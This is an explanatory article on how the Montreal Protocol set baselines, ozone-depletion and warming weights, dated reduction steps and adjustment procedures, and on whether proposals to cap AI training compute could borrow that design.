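# Ozone-treaty baselines and reduction schedules as a model for limits on AI training compute

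## The ozone treaty and limits on AI training compute

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each country may produce and consume. Each country's baseline is its level in a reference year or years. The permitted level then falls from that baseline in dated steps. For most of the chemicals, it falls to zero, apart from some exempted uses.

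Since 2023, researchers have proposed an international limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several of them cite the ozone treaty as a precedent. Some see it as a general sign that countries can agree on hard limits, while others identify particular institutions worth imitating.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

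Ozone is a gas with three oxygen atoms in each molecule. Nearly 90 percent of natural ozone is in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up, where it absorbs the sun's most dangerous ultraviolet radiation. Only about three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere are ozone, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. When ozone is lost, more radiation gets through, which raises rates of skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and marine life.

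Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) date from the 1920s, when they replaced flammable or noxious refrigerants. They are non-toxic and do not burn, and by the mid-1970s manufacturers relied on them for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning electronic parts. The stability that made them attractive also makes them harmful, because they last for decades, long enough to reach the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published research, which later won them a Nobel Prize, showing that CFCs release chlorine there and that the chlorine destroys ozone. The chlorine acts as a catalyst and is not used up, so a single atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules.

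Ozone-depleting chemicals are easier to limit because their chemistry does not change. A tonne of CFC-11, one of the common CFCs, destroys about as much ozone if made today as it did in 1987. The treaty can therefore give each chemical a fixed weight, called its ozone-depleting potential, and add the weighted amounts of different chemicals into one total.

Governments began with research. The United Nations Environment Programme adopted a plan for studying and monitoring the ozone layer in 1977, and decided in 1981 to draft a general convention. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research, cooperation and monitoring, but it didn't control any chemicals, which disappointed many at the time. That year three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, confirmed a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal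 Protocol, which controlled CFCs and halons, a family of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

The first cuts were limited. Mostafa Tolba, the former UN environment chief who helped broker the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here*, an October 2026 opinion article in The New Indian Express. Governments later added chemicals and required deeper cuts, and they gave developing countries more time and a fund to help pay for the change. Countries have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances. Under current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

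### Training compute and why treaties would limit it

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by passing data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a quantity, like tonnes of a chemical. Chip makers quote similar-looking figures in FLOP per second, which measure speed.

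By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

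Developers seldom publish the inputs to such a calculation for the largest models, so outsiders have to work from the hardware. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt development before AI far surpasses people, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to its notes, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 100,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, roughly 250 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because newer chips are faster, training runs differ in length and no developer keeps every chip fully busy.

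A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a legal duty begins, such as reporting or approval. A compute ceiling is a threshold above which training is prohibited. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest using both. National authorities would audit and more closely monitor runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold", and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. The "global compute cap" in Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is also a ceiling. Some proposed ceilings are low by current standards. MIRI's draft, described in its *Summary* (2026), would prohibit all training above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

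MIRI concedes in the notes to its draft that limiting what a system can do would be preferable to limiting compute, but no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the other candidates in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Model architecture and training algorithms are hard to quantify, and the number of parameters correlates with training compute but is harder to monitor. Compute requires chips, buildings and electricity, and cloud companies already keep records of it for billing. Christoph (2026) emphasizes these records in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, but cautions that "Compute is not harm".

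Records that are good enough for billing are not yet good enough for a treaty between rivals. International proposals depend on tools such as metering built into the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that none of these tools yet meets the standard governance would need. Engineers may solve this measurement problem.

Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, is a harder problem because even perfect measurement would not solve it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the bottom of that range, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10^23 next year. A fixed ceiling that at first prevented developers from training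 a dangerous model would therefore eventually allow it. Barnett concludes that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train dangerous models with less compute than it allows. The ozone treaty did not face this problem with CFC-11, because the amount needed to cause a given amount of ozone damage did not shrink in this way.

### Three claims about the ozone precedent

People who cite the Montreal Protocol in discussions of AI may be making any of three claims. The first is that the treaty shows global limits on a profitable technology are possible. The second is that AI governance should copy the treaty's institutions, such as its scientific panels or its fund for developing countries. The third is that an AI treaty should copy its schedule of dated percentage cuts from a baseline. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, the treaty could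 show that countries can cooperate even if its timetable suits only chemicals.

The claim about possibility is the most common and the easiest to defend. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, makes it cautiously in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier version of MIRI's treaty. He lists the Protocol after the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons agreements as an "interesting precedent". He argues that governments have done somewhat similar things before, so regulating AI is not a crazy idea, but that this does not make the task normal or easy. His main reason for caution is that much more money is involved in AI. He puts the market for CFCs around 1987 at about $10 billion and compares it with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares at the time of the talk.

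One figure appears to describe sales and the other a company's worth, so they are not directly comparable. Taken at face value, they differ by a factor of 400, whereas Scher describes an industry "something like one and a half orders of magnitude larger", or about thirty times. Either ratio supports his conclusion that the governments that limited CFCs were restraining a much smaller business.

Your Undivided Attention's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a podcast episode with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, also looks to the Montreal Protocol for lessons about AI. Its summary says that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal to sign the treaty, but 198 is the number of parties that have ratified it over the years since. The treaty reached near-universal membership gradually, and this matters when it is used as proof of what is possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)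 attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial arrangements that made joining attractive, and warns that AI moves faster and involves more varied actors.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium above a set amount of training compute, with a suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The paper says that MAGIC "has precedence as an institution" and gives the phase-out of CFCs as its first example. The Protocol is a poor precedent for such an institution because it restricted production by everyone and did not reserve the making of CFCs to a single international plant. It supports the moratorium but gives little support to the monopoly. The paper also describes the phase-out as a move to "safer HFC technology". Hydrofluorocarbons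 (HFCs) do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to bring them under the Protocol too.

In one respect, though, the MAGIC paper is closer to the ozone treaty's approach than most later proposals are. Hausenloy and colleagues recognize that better algorithms will make compute a weaker proxy for capability, so they propose to "lower the threshold over time". They do not specify the starting point, the size of the reductions or the dates.

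Claims about institutions are more specific. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) names the Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, which reviews research on ozone depletion, as a possible model for a Commission on Frontier AI that would build scientific consensus. The paper also lists the equivalent bodies for climate change and biodiversity, so its argument does not depend on anything specific to ozone.

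The closest scholarly comparison is Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke assumes an agreement that caps training compute and asks under what conditions the parties should relax the cap. He examines the exit clauses of earlier agreements, most of them on arms control but also including the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. He borrows from the Vienna Convention the idea of agreeing first and settling the difficult specification later. He recommends that the parties spend five years under the cap while a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening it.

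Finke departs from the ozone precedent in one respect, arguing that restrictions on AI should apply from the first day and that only the terms for relaxing them can wait. Countries could start with a convention without controls in 1985, but he describes ozone depletion as slow and approximately linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. His limit would move in the opposite direction from the Protocol's, rising in gradual steps as the parties satisfy themselves that larger training runs are safe. He accepts that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a fixed limit, but he does not propose lowering the limit to compensate.

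As of October 2026, there appears to be no published draft that sets a baseline year for training compute and reduces compute from that level in percentage steps, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. The closest in wording is a 2026 essay by Baxter, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, which calls for a treaty "modelled on the Montreal Protocol". Baxter bases the parallel on what inspectors can count. Governments could measure CFC production in the 1980s, and they could measure compute today because the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated in few places. The treaty would place "a verifiable ceiling on the scale of training runs", but the essay gives no baseline or schedule of cuts for that ceiling.

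Other proposals resemble the schedule more closely but draw on pollution markets. Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and let developers trade permits under the cap. He notes that the European carbon market recovered from a weak start when regulators tightened its cap, but he doesn't specify a reference year for compute or how fast the cap should tighten. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) starts from emissions schemes whose caps fall each year, but it would cap inference (running finished models), not training, to make AI more efficient. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government require companies to devote a percentage of their compute to safety research, but a company could comply while increasing its total compute.

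One likely reason for the gap is that the AI drafts borrow from arms control. MIRI modelled its statement of purpose on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher's talk draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency for its inspectors. People who start from arms control tend to think of a limit that nobody may exceed, and a percentage of last year's consumption is not an obvious way to set one.

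The Protocol's reduction schedule may also fail to transfer to training compute. Its drafters could set a series of percentage cuts because a tonne of CFC-11 would do the same harm at the end of the schedule as at the beginning, so each cut in tonnes reduced the damage. A cut in permitted training compute might not reduce the danger, because better algorithms lower the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model. If algorithms improve faster than the ceiling comes down, the most capable model that a developer may lawfully train becomes more capable every year, even when each scheduled reduction takes effect on time.

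## Baselines, freezes and reduction steps in the Montreal Protocol

The percentages in the Montreal Protocol apply to a figure that each government calculates every year from its production, imports and exports of controlled chemicals. How strict a 20 percent cut is depends on the rules for calculating that figure and on the baseline year. Governments wrote these rules for CFCs and halons in 1987 and later had to rework them, first for weaker ozone-depleting chemicals and then for gases that do not deplete ozone.

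### Production, consumption and the calculated level

A country's production under the Montreal Protocol can be lower than its factories' output. Article 1, in the University of Oslo's online copy of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, defines production as the amount made, minus any amount destroyed with technology the parties have approved and any amount used entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Recycled and reused chemicals do not count as production. The 1987 wording, on the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, subtracted only the destroyed amount, and the parties added the feedstock deduction later. Both deductions cover chemicals that should never reach the stratosphere.

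The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, regardless of when anyone uses the chemical. A tonne that a company makes in 1990 and keeps in a warehouse until 1995 counts toward 1990 consumption. Governments could therefore calculate consumption without knowing what was in each refrigerator or spray can.

A country that makes the chemicals has a limit on production and another on consumption. A production limit alone would let it close its factories and import as much as before, while a consumption limit alone would let it go on making CFCs for export.

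The treaty weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the amount of ozone that a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* assigns an ODP of 1 to CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 to CFC-113, and 0.6 to CFC-115. The halons have ODPs of 3, 6 and 10. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, a government multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its ODP and adds up the results to get the calculated level.

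Governments calculate a separate total for each group of chemicals, and CFCs and halons are in different groups. If the two shared a total, a country could give up one tonne of halon-1301 and use ten more tonnes of CFC-11, because halon-1301 has ten times the weight per tonne.

Suppose that in its baseline year a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-115, imports 20 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-11. Its calculated levels, in ODP-weighted tonnes, are:

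- Production: (100 × 1) + (50 × 0.6) = 130
- Imports: 20 × 1 = 20
- Exports: 30 × 1 = 30
- Consumption: 130 + 20 − 30 = 120

A freeze holds this country's consumption at 120. An 80 percent limit brings it down to 96, and a 50 percent limit to 60. The government decides how to make the cuts. To go from 120 to 96, it could give up 24 tonnes of CFC-11, 40 tonnes of CFC-115, or a mix of the two.

From 1 January 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating its consumption. If the 30 tonnes of CFC-11 in the example went to such a country in 1993, the exporter's consumption would be 150 instead of 120. Its baseline would remain 120, because the rule did not apply to earlier years. An exporter close to its limit therefore had good reason to sell only to members.

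The ODPs are estimates, and the parties can revise them. In 1995 they lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6, as the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. Until the parties revise an ODP, the treaty's number applies, even if scientists have a newer estimate. WMO (2022), an assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies, gives updated ODPs, some of which may differ from the treaty's. Where scientists have only a range, governments must use the highest value. The range for HCFC-235 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* is 0.03 to 0.52, so a country counts every tonne as 0.52, although the true figure could be a seventeenth of that.

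### The CFC schedule of 1987 and its replacement

Each country's baseline for CFCs was its own calculated level in 1986. The original timetable, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, froze CFCs at that level from the first day of the seventh month after the treaty entered into force. The summary table in the Secretariat's *Annex A* gives this date as 1 July 1989. The limit was then to fall to 80 percent of the baseline from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998, the lowest level in the schedule. Halons were only to be frozen at their 1986 level, from the start of 1992.

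The 50 percent step would take effect unless the parties cancelled it by a two-thirds vote. The countries voting to cancel it also had to account for two thirds of the parties' CFC consumption.

Governments chose 1986 as the baseline year after it had ended, so countries generally couldn't raise their baselines by making more CFCs. They made an exception for unfinished plants. A country outside the developing-country group could add a new plant's output to its 1986 production if the plant was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987 and national legislation had provided for it before 1987. The country had to complete the plant by the end of 1990 and keep national consumption at or below 0.5 kilograms per person.

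The limits on production were also looser than those on consumption. Countries could exceed the production limit by 10 percent of the baseline, or 15 percent from 1998, to supply developing countries or take over output from another member. The country in the example has a production baseline of 130 weighted tonnes, so with the full allowance it could produce 143 weighted tonnes under the freeze, 117 under the 80 percent step and 84.5 under the 50 percent step. Countries that produced less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986 could transfer part of their production rights to one another as long as their combined total stayed within the limits.

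In 1990 governments replaced both percentage steps before either took effect, and they later tightened the replacements. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A*, in its present text, sets the limit for developed countries at 25 percent of the 1986 baseline from 1994 and at zero from 1996. The table applies both timetables to the country in the example.

| Period | Limit under the 1987 schedule | Limit under the tightened schedule | Example country, tonnes a year under each |
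|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 to June 1993 | 100% | 100% | 120 and 120 |
| July to December 1993 | 80% | 100% | 96 and 120 |
| 1994 and 1995 | 80% | 25% | 96 and 30 |
| January 1996 to June 1998 | 80% | 0 | 96 and 0 |
| From July 1998 | 50% | 0 | 60 and 0 |

Article 2A allowed a country to consume 150 percent of its 1986 level from 1 July 1991 to 31 December 1992. That period lasted eighteen months, so the annual rate was still 100 percent. The period was longer than a year because governments were moving from control years that began in July to calendar years.

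The tightened schedule was slightly looser than the 1987 schedule in the second half of 1993, when the earlier schedule's 80 percent limit would have applied, and much stricter afterwards. Between July 1989 and the end of 2000, the example country could have consumed 1,110 weighted tonnes under the 1987 schedule and 600 under its replacement. The gap would then have grown by 60 tonnes a year, because the 1987 limits never fell to zero. CFCs last so long that total consumption is a better guide to the damage than consumption in any one year.

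Even the 1996 phase-out of CFCs in developed countries had exceptions. The parties could permit CFCs for uses they agreed were essential. Developed countries could also keep making CFCs for developing countries, at first up to their average annual production for that purpose from 1995 to 1997. This allowance fell to 80 percent of the average in 2003, 50 percent in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

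### Room for substitutes in the HCFC baseline

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are similar chemicals that manufacturers adopted as substitutes for CFCs. They also destroy ozone, but much less per tonne. HCFC-22, a refrigerant, has an ozone-depletion potential (ODP) of 0.055, so about 18 tonnes of it do as much damage as one tonne of CFC-11.

A baseline consisting only of past HCFC use would have caused a problem. A country that still relied on CFCs would have had little HCFC use to its name, and so almost no room to switch. The formula in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2F* gives developed countries credit for the CFCs that they had to replace:

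HCFC consumption baseline = 1989 HCFC consumption + 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption

The HCFC baseline includes 2.8 percent of a country's 1989 CFC consumption, weighted by ozone depletion potential (ODP). This allowance is more generous than it looks because HCFC-22 has an ODP of only 0.055, compared with 1 for CFC-11. Each tonne of CFC-11 consumed in 1989 added 0.028 ODP-weighted tonnes to the baseline, enough for about 0.51 tonnes of HCFC-22 (0.028 ÷ 0.055).

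Suppose the example country still consumed 120 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989, along with 40 tonnes of HCFC-22. Its HCFCs come to 40 × 0.055 = 2.2 weighted tonnes, and the CFC share adds 0.028 × 120 = 3.36. The baseline is 5.56 weighted tonnes, equivalent to about 101 tonnes of HCFC-22. Under the freeze, the country could use about two and a half times as much HCFC-22 as it did in 1989.

Developed countries had to keep consumption within this baseline from 1996. The limit fell to 65 percent of the baseline in 2004, 25 percent in 2010, 10 percent in 2015 and zero in 2020. Until 2030 they may still consume up to 0.5 percent of the baseline each year, but only for servicing refrigeration, air-conditioning and fire equipment that existed at the start of 2020, for solvents used in making rocket engines, and for aerosols that treat burns. For the example country, this allowance is half a tonne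 of HCFC-22 a year.

The limit on HCFC production came later, in 2004. Its baseline is the average of the consumption figure from the formula above and a production figure calculated the same way. The baseline was therefore lower than the production figure for countries that made far more than they consumed, and higher for countries that imported most of their supply.

### Later baselines for developing countries

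Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s. Percentage cuts from 1986 levels would have permanently given the smallest allowances to the countries with the fewest refrigerators. Article 5 of the treaty gives developing countries later baselines and later deadlines.

A developing country qualified under the current text of *Article 5* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) if its annual consumption of CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty entered into force for it, or at any later time until 1999. Its CFC baseline is its average consumption for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. A country of 50 million people would therefore have a baseline of at most 15,000 tonnes. If its consumption in those years averaged 9,000 tonnes, its baseline would be 9,000. If it averaged 20,000 tonnes, its baseline would be 15,000, and it would also be in breach, because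 annual consumption is capped at the same 0.3 kilograms per person.

| Chemicals and countries | Baseline for consumption | Limits as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed countries | 1986 | 100% from July 1989, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| CFCs, Article 5 parties | Average of 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | 100% from July 1999, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007, zero from 2010 |
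| HCFCs, developed countries | 1989 HCFCs plus 2.8% of 1989 CFCs | 100% from 1996, 65% from 2004, 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020 |
| HCFCs, Article 5 parties | Average of 2009–10 | 100% from 2013, 90% from 2015, 65% from 2020, 32.5% from 2025, zero from 2030 |

Article 5 parties have a ten-year delay, but their CFC phase-out came fourteen years after that of developed countries. The ten years are counted from the timetable that governments adopted in London in June 1990. Developed countries later brought their own final date forward to 1996, while the date for Article 5 parties stayed the same. The HCFC phase-out for Article 5 parties is set for 2030, but from 2030 to 2040 each may still consume an average of 2.5 percent of its baseline a year, for the same short list of purposes as in developed countries.

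Developed countries' CFC baseline used a year that had already passed, while Article 5 parties' baseline years were still in the future when governments chose them. The 1987 version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* already includes the years 1995 to 1997, and governments chose 2009 and 2010 for HCFCs in a 2007 decision (University of Oregon, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*).

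A future baseline leaves a poor country room to grow, but it also rewards a government for letting consumption rise before the reference years. For CFCs, the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person capped that rise. Governments set no per-person limit for HCFCs or HFCs.

### HFCs and the fixed weights of the Kigali Amendment

HFCs are greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. A country's ODP-weighted total for HFCs would be zero however much it used, so governments needed another unit when they decided in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to control these gases.

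The treaty measures HFCs by global warming potential (GWP), which compares the heat that a given mass of a gas traps over 100 years with the heat the same mass of carbon dioxide traps. HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, has a GWP of 1,430, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The values for other HFCs range from 12 for HFC-161 to 14,800 for HFC-23.

Estimates of GWP change as research improves. UNEP OzonAction's *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants*, a fact sheet from the UN programme that helps countries comply with the Protocol, shows that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the 100-year figure for HFC-134a at 1,300 in 1995, 1,430 in 2007 and 1,300 again in 2014. The parties wrote 1,430 into the treaty, and every government must use it in its reports whatever the latest assessment finds. If the weights followed each new assessment,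 a country could exceed its limit, or gain room under it, without changing how much gas it used.

The 100-year period for calculating global warming potential is a convention. Over 20 years, the IPCC's 2014 value for HFC-134a is 3,710. A treaty that used 20-year values would put more pressure on countries to cut gases that cause most of their warming early.

Over two decades the panel's estimates for HFC-134a stayed within 10 percent of one another, and the revisions corrected earlier measurements of the same molecule. A fixed weight for training compute would become inaccurate much faster. Even at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, it would be off by a factor of 9 after two years.

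Like the HCFC baseline, the HFC baseline adds a share of the older chemicals to recent use. Countries were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs, so recent HFC use alone would have understated what they were about to need. For most developed countries, the formula in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2J* is the average HFC level for 2011 to 2013 plus 15 percent of the HCFC baseline, all in carbon dioxide equivalent. The HCFC baseline includes 2.8 percent of 1989 CFC consumption, which also has to be converted, so CFCs now have warming weights as well as ozone-depletion potentials (ODPs). The weight for CFC-12, for example, is 10,900 in the NUS Centre for International Law's *The Montreal Protocol* (2019).

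Governments divided themselves into four groups. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists the five non-Article 5 countries with a slower start and the ten Article 5 parties with the latest dates.

| Countries | Baseline | Limits as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | Average HFCs for 2011–13 plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
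| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Average HFCs for 2011–13 plus 25% of the HCFC baseline | 95% from 2020, 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Most Article 5 parties (group 1) | Average HFCs for 2020–22 plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |
| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (group 2) | Average HFCs for 2024–26 plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |

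Adding a share of HCFCs to the baseline makes the early cuts much smaller than the percentages suggest. Suppose a developed country with the 15 percent share used an average of 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a in its reference years, or 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and has an HCFC baseline of 1 million tonnes in the same units. Its total baseline is 1.58 million tonnes. The first limit, 90 percent of that baseline, is 1.42 million tonnes, which allows 994 tonnes of HFC-134a, less than 1 percent below the country's average use in the reference years.

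The same country in group 1 would have a baseline of 1.43 million plus 0.65 million, or 2.08 million. Its freeze would allow 1,455 tonnes of HFC-134a, 45 percent more than it had been using. The effect is smaller for a country with fewer HCFCs, but the percentages always apply to a baseline larger than the country's recorded HFC use.

Growth before the baseline years adds to this. World HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, according to *The Kigali Amendment*, a draft briefing note by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat for the agreement's tenth anniversary. If a group 2 country's use grew by 10 percent a year, it would be 2.4 times as high in 2025, the middle of its reference period, as in 2016, when governments made the agreement. In October 2026 the ten group 2 countries are still in the last of their three reference years, while most developed countries are already limited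 to 60 percent of their baselines. Governments also left open a further two-year delay for group 2, depending on a review of the available technology.

A percentage limit also needs records of the reference years. In a report covering 2024 data, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat listed six countries that had recently ratified the Kigali Amendment but had not yet reported their HFC baselines.

### Why Kigali is a phase-down

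CFC and HCFC limits end at zero, with exceptions for particular uses. HFC limits end at 15 or 20 percent of the baseline, and a country may use that remainder for any purpose indefinitely. UNEP expects these limits to cut global HFC use by around 85 percent before 2050.

According to the Secretariat's briefing note, substitutes existed for many but not all uses of HFCs when governments agreed on Kigali. Air conditioning in very hot places was one of the difficult cases. Thirty-four listed countries may claim an exemption for three types of air conditioner, on top of their ordinary allowance, where no suitable alternative exists. The exemption applies in places where the average peak monthly temperature exceeds 35°C for at least two months a year. It lasts four years at first, and the parties can extend it after a technical review.

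The weights are another reason not to require zero, because HFCs differ so much in their warming effect that a country can meet a low limit by changing gases. The developed country above ends with an allowance of 237,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That would let it use 166 tonnes of HFC-134a, a sixth of what it once used, or about 1,900 tonnes of HFC-152a, which has a GWP of 124. The second option is nearly twice the country's original HFC tonnage, with 17 percent of the original warming effect. HFC-152a cannot replace HFC-134a in every use, so this calculation shows what complete substitution would allow and is not a forecast.

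HFC-23 needed a separate rule because much of it is a by-product of HCFC-22 production, and a limit on what companies make for sale would miss what escapes from factory vents. Since 2020 the parties have had to destroy these emissions as far as practicable, using approved technology. Governments must calculate the emissions from each facility, including leaks from equipment, as well as national totals for production and consumption.

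## How the limits are tightened: ozone adjustments and AI treaty drafts

Developed countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996, instead of only halving them, because the Montreal Protocol has a procedure for tightening its own limits without a new treaty. An AI treaty would need such a procedure even more because of algorithmic progress. The main AI treaty drafts allow the compute limit to be lowered, but they differ on who may lower it and who must consent.

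### Assessment and adjustment

Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts, who have a year to report.

Article 2(9) lets the parties act on what they learn by revising the ozone-depleting potentials and the global warming potentials, and by deciding on further cuts and the "scope, amount and timing" of each. The treaty calls these changes adjustments. Even if the experts find a limit too loose, it stays the same until governments agree to change it.

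The Secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two thirds of those present and voting may adopt the adjustment, but only if a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting also support it. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then notifies every party. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the decision sets another date, and it binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

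Suppose 150 countries vote, of which 110 are Article 5 parties. If all 110 vote yes and the other 40 vote no, the proposal fails despite 73 percent support. If 79 Article 5 parties and 21 of the others vote yes, it passes with exactly two thirds, and the 50 countries that voted no must comply. A country that cannot accept the result can leave the treaty, but it cannot stay in and keep the old limit. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus and are not known to have used this vote. The option of a vote still affects negotiations, because a government that holds out alone knows that the others can go ahead.

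Originally, under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could together block any tightening. The London Amendment (UNEP's *Annex II*, 1990) replaced that condition with the two group majorities. This moved the blocking power from the biggest users to developing countries as a group and the remaining countries as a group.

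### London and Copenhagen

The parties first used the procedure in London in June 1990. Under the adjustments in UNEP's *Annex I* (1990), the limit on CFCs would fall to 50 percent of the baseline in 1995, 15 percent in 1997 and zero in 2000. The parties agreed to halve halons by 1995 and end them by 2000, apart from essential uses. They also agreed to meet again in 1992 to review the CFC schedule "with the objective of accelerating" it. This committed them to a date and a direction for the next discussion, but not to any particular cut.

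The parties to the Montreal Protocol met as planned in Copenhagen in November 1992. They moved the CFC phase-out forward by four years, to 1996, and the halon phase-out forward by six years, to 1994. The new schedule, in UNEP's *Annex I* (1992), replaced the London percentage cuts before any of them took effect.

Both meetings also adopted amendments, which take longer. An adjustment can only change the limits and weights for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention (English text in *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1989). If consensus fails, two thirds of a protocol's parties can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the governments that ratify it. This vote is easier to win than a vote on an adjustment, which also requires group majorities. The stricter rule for adjustments makes sense because they bind even the countries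 that voted against them.

The dates show how much time the two routes took.

| Meeting | Decisions adopted | Adjustments in force for all parties | Amendment in force for those that had ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 14 June 1994 |

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) gives the first adjustment date. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives the second, along with the date for the London Amendment. The United Nations' *Entry into force of the amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1994) gives the date for the Copenhagen Amendment.

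The two sets of adjustments took a little over eight months and almost ten months to take effect, longer than the six months in the treaty, because the six months run from the depositary's notice, not the vote. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that most of the next set, adopted on 7 December 1995, would take effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996. With the notice period before the meeting, a government that proposed a tighter limit could expect to wait well over a year before the limit bound anyone.

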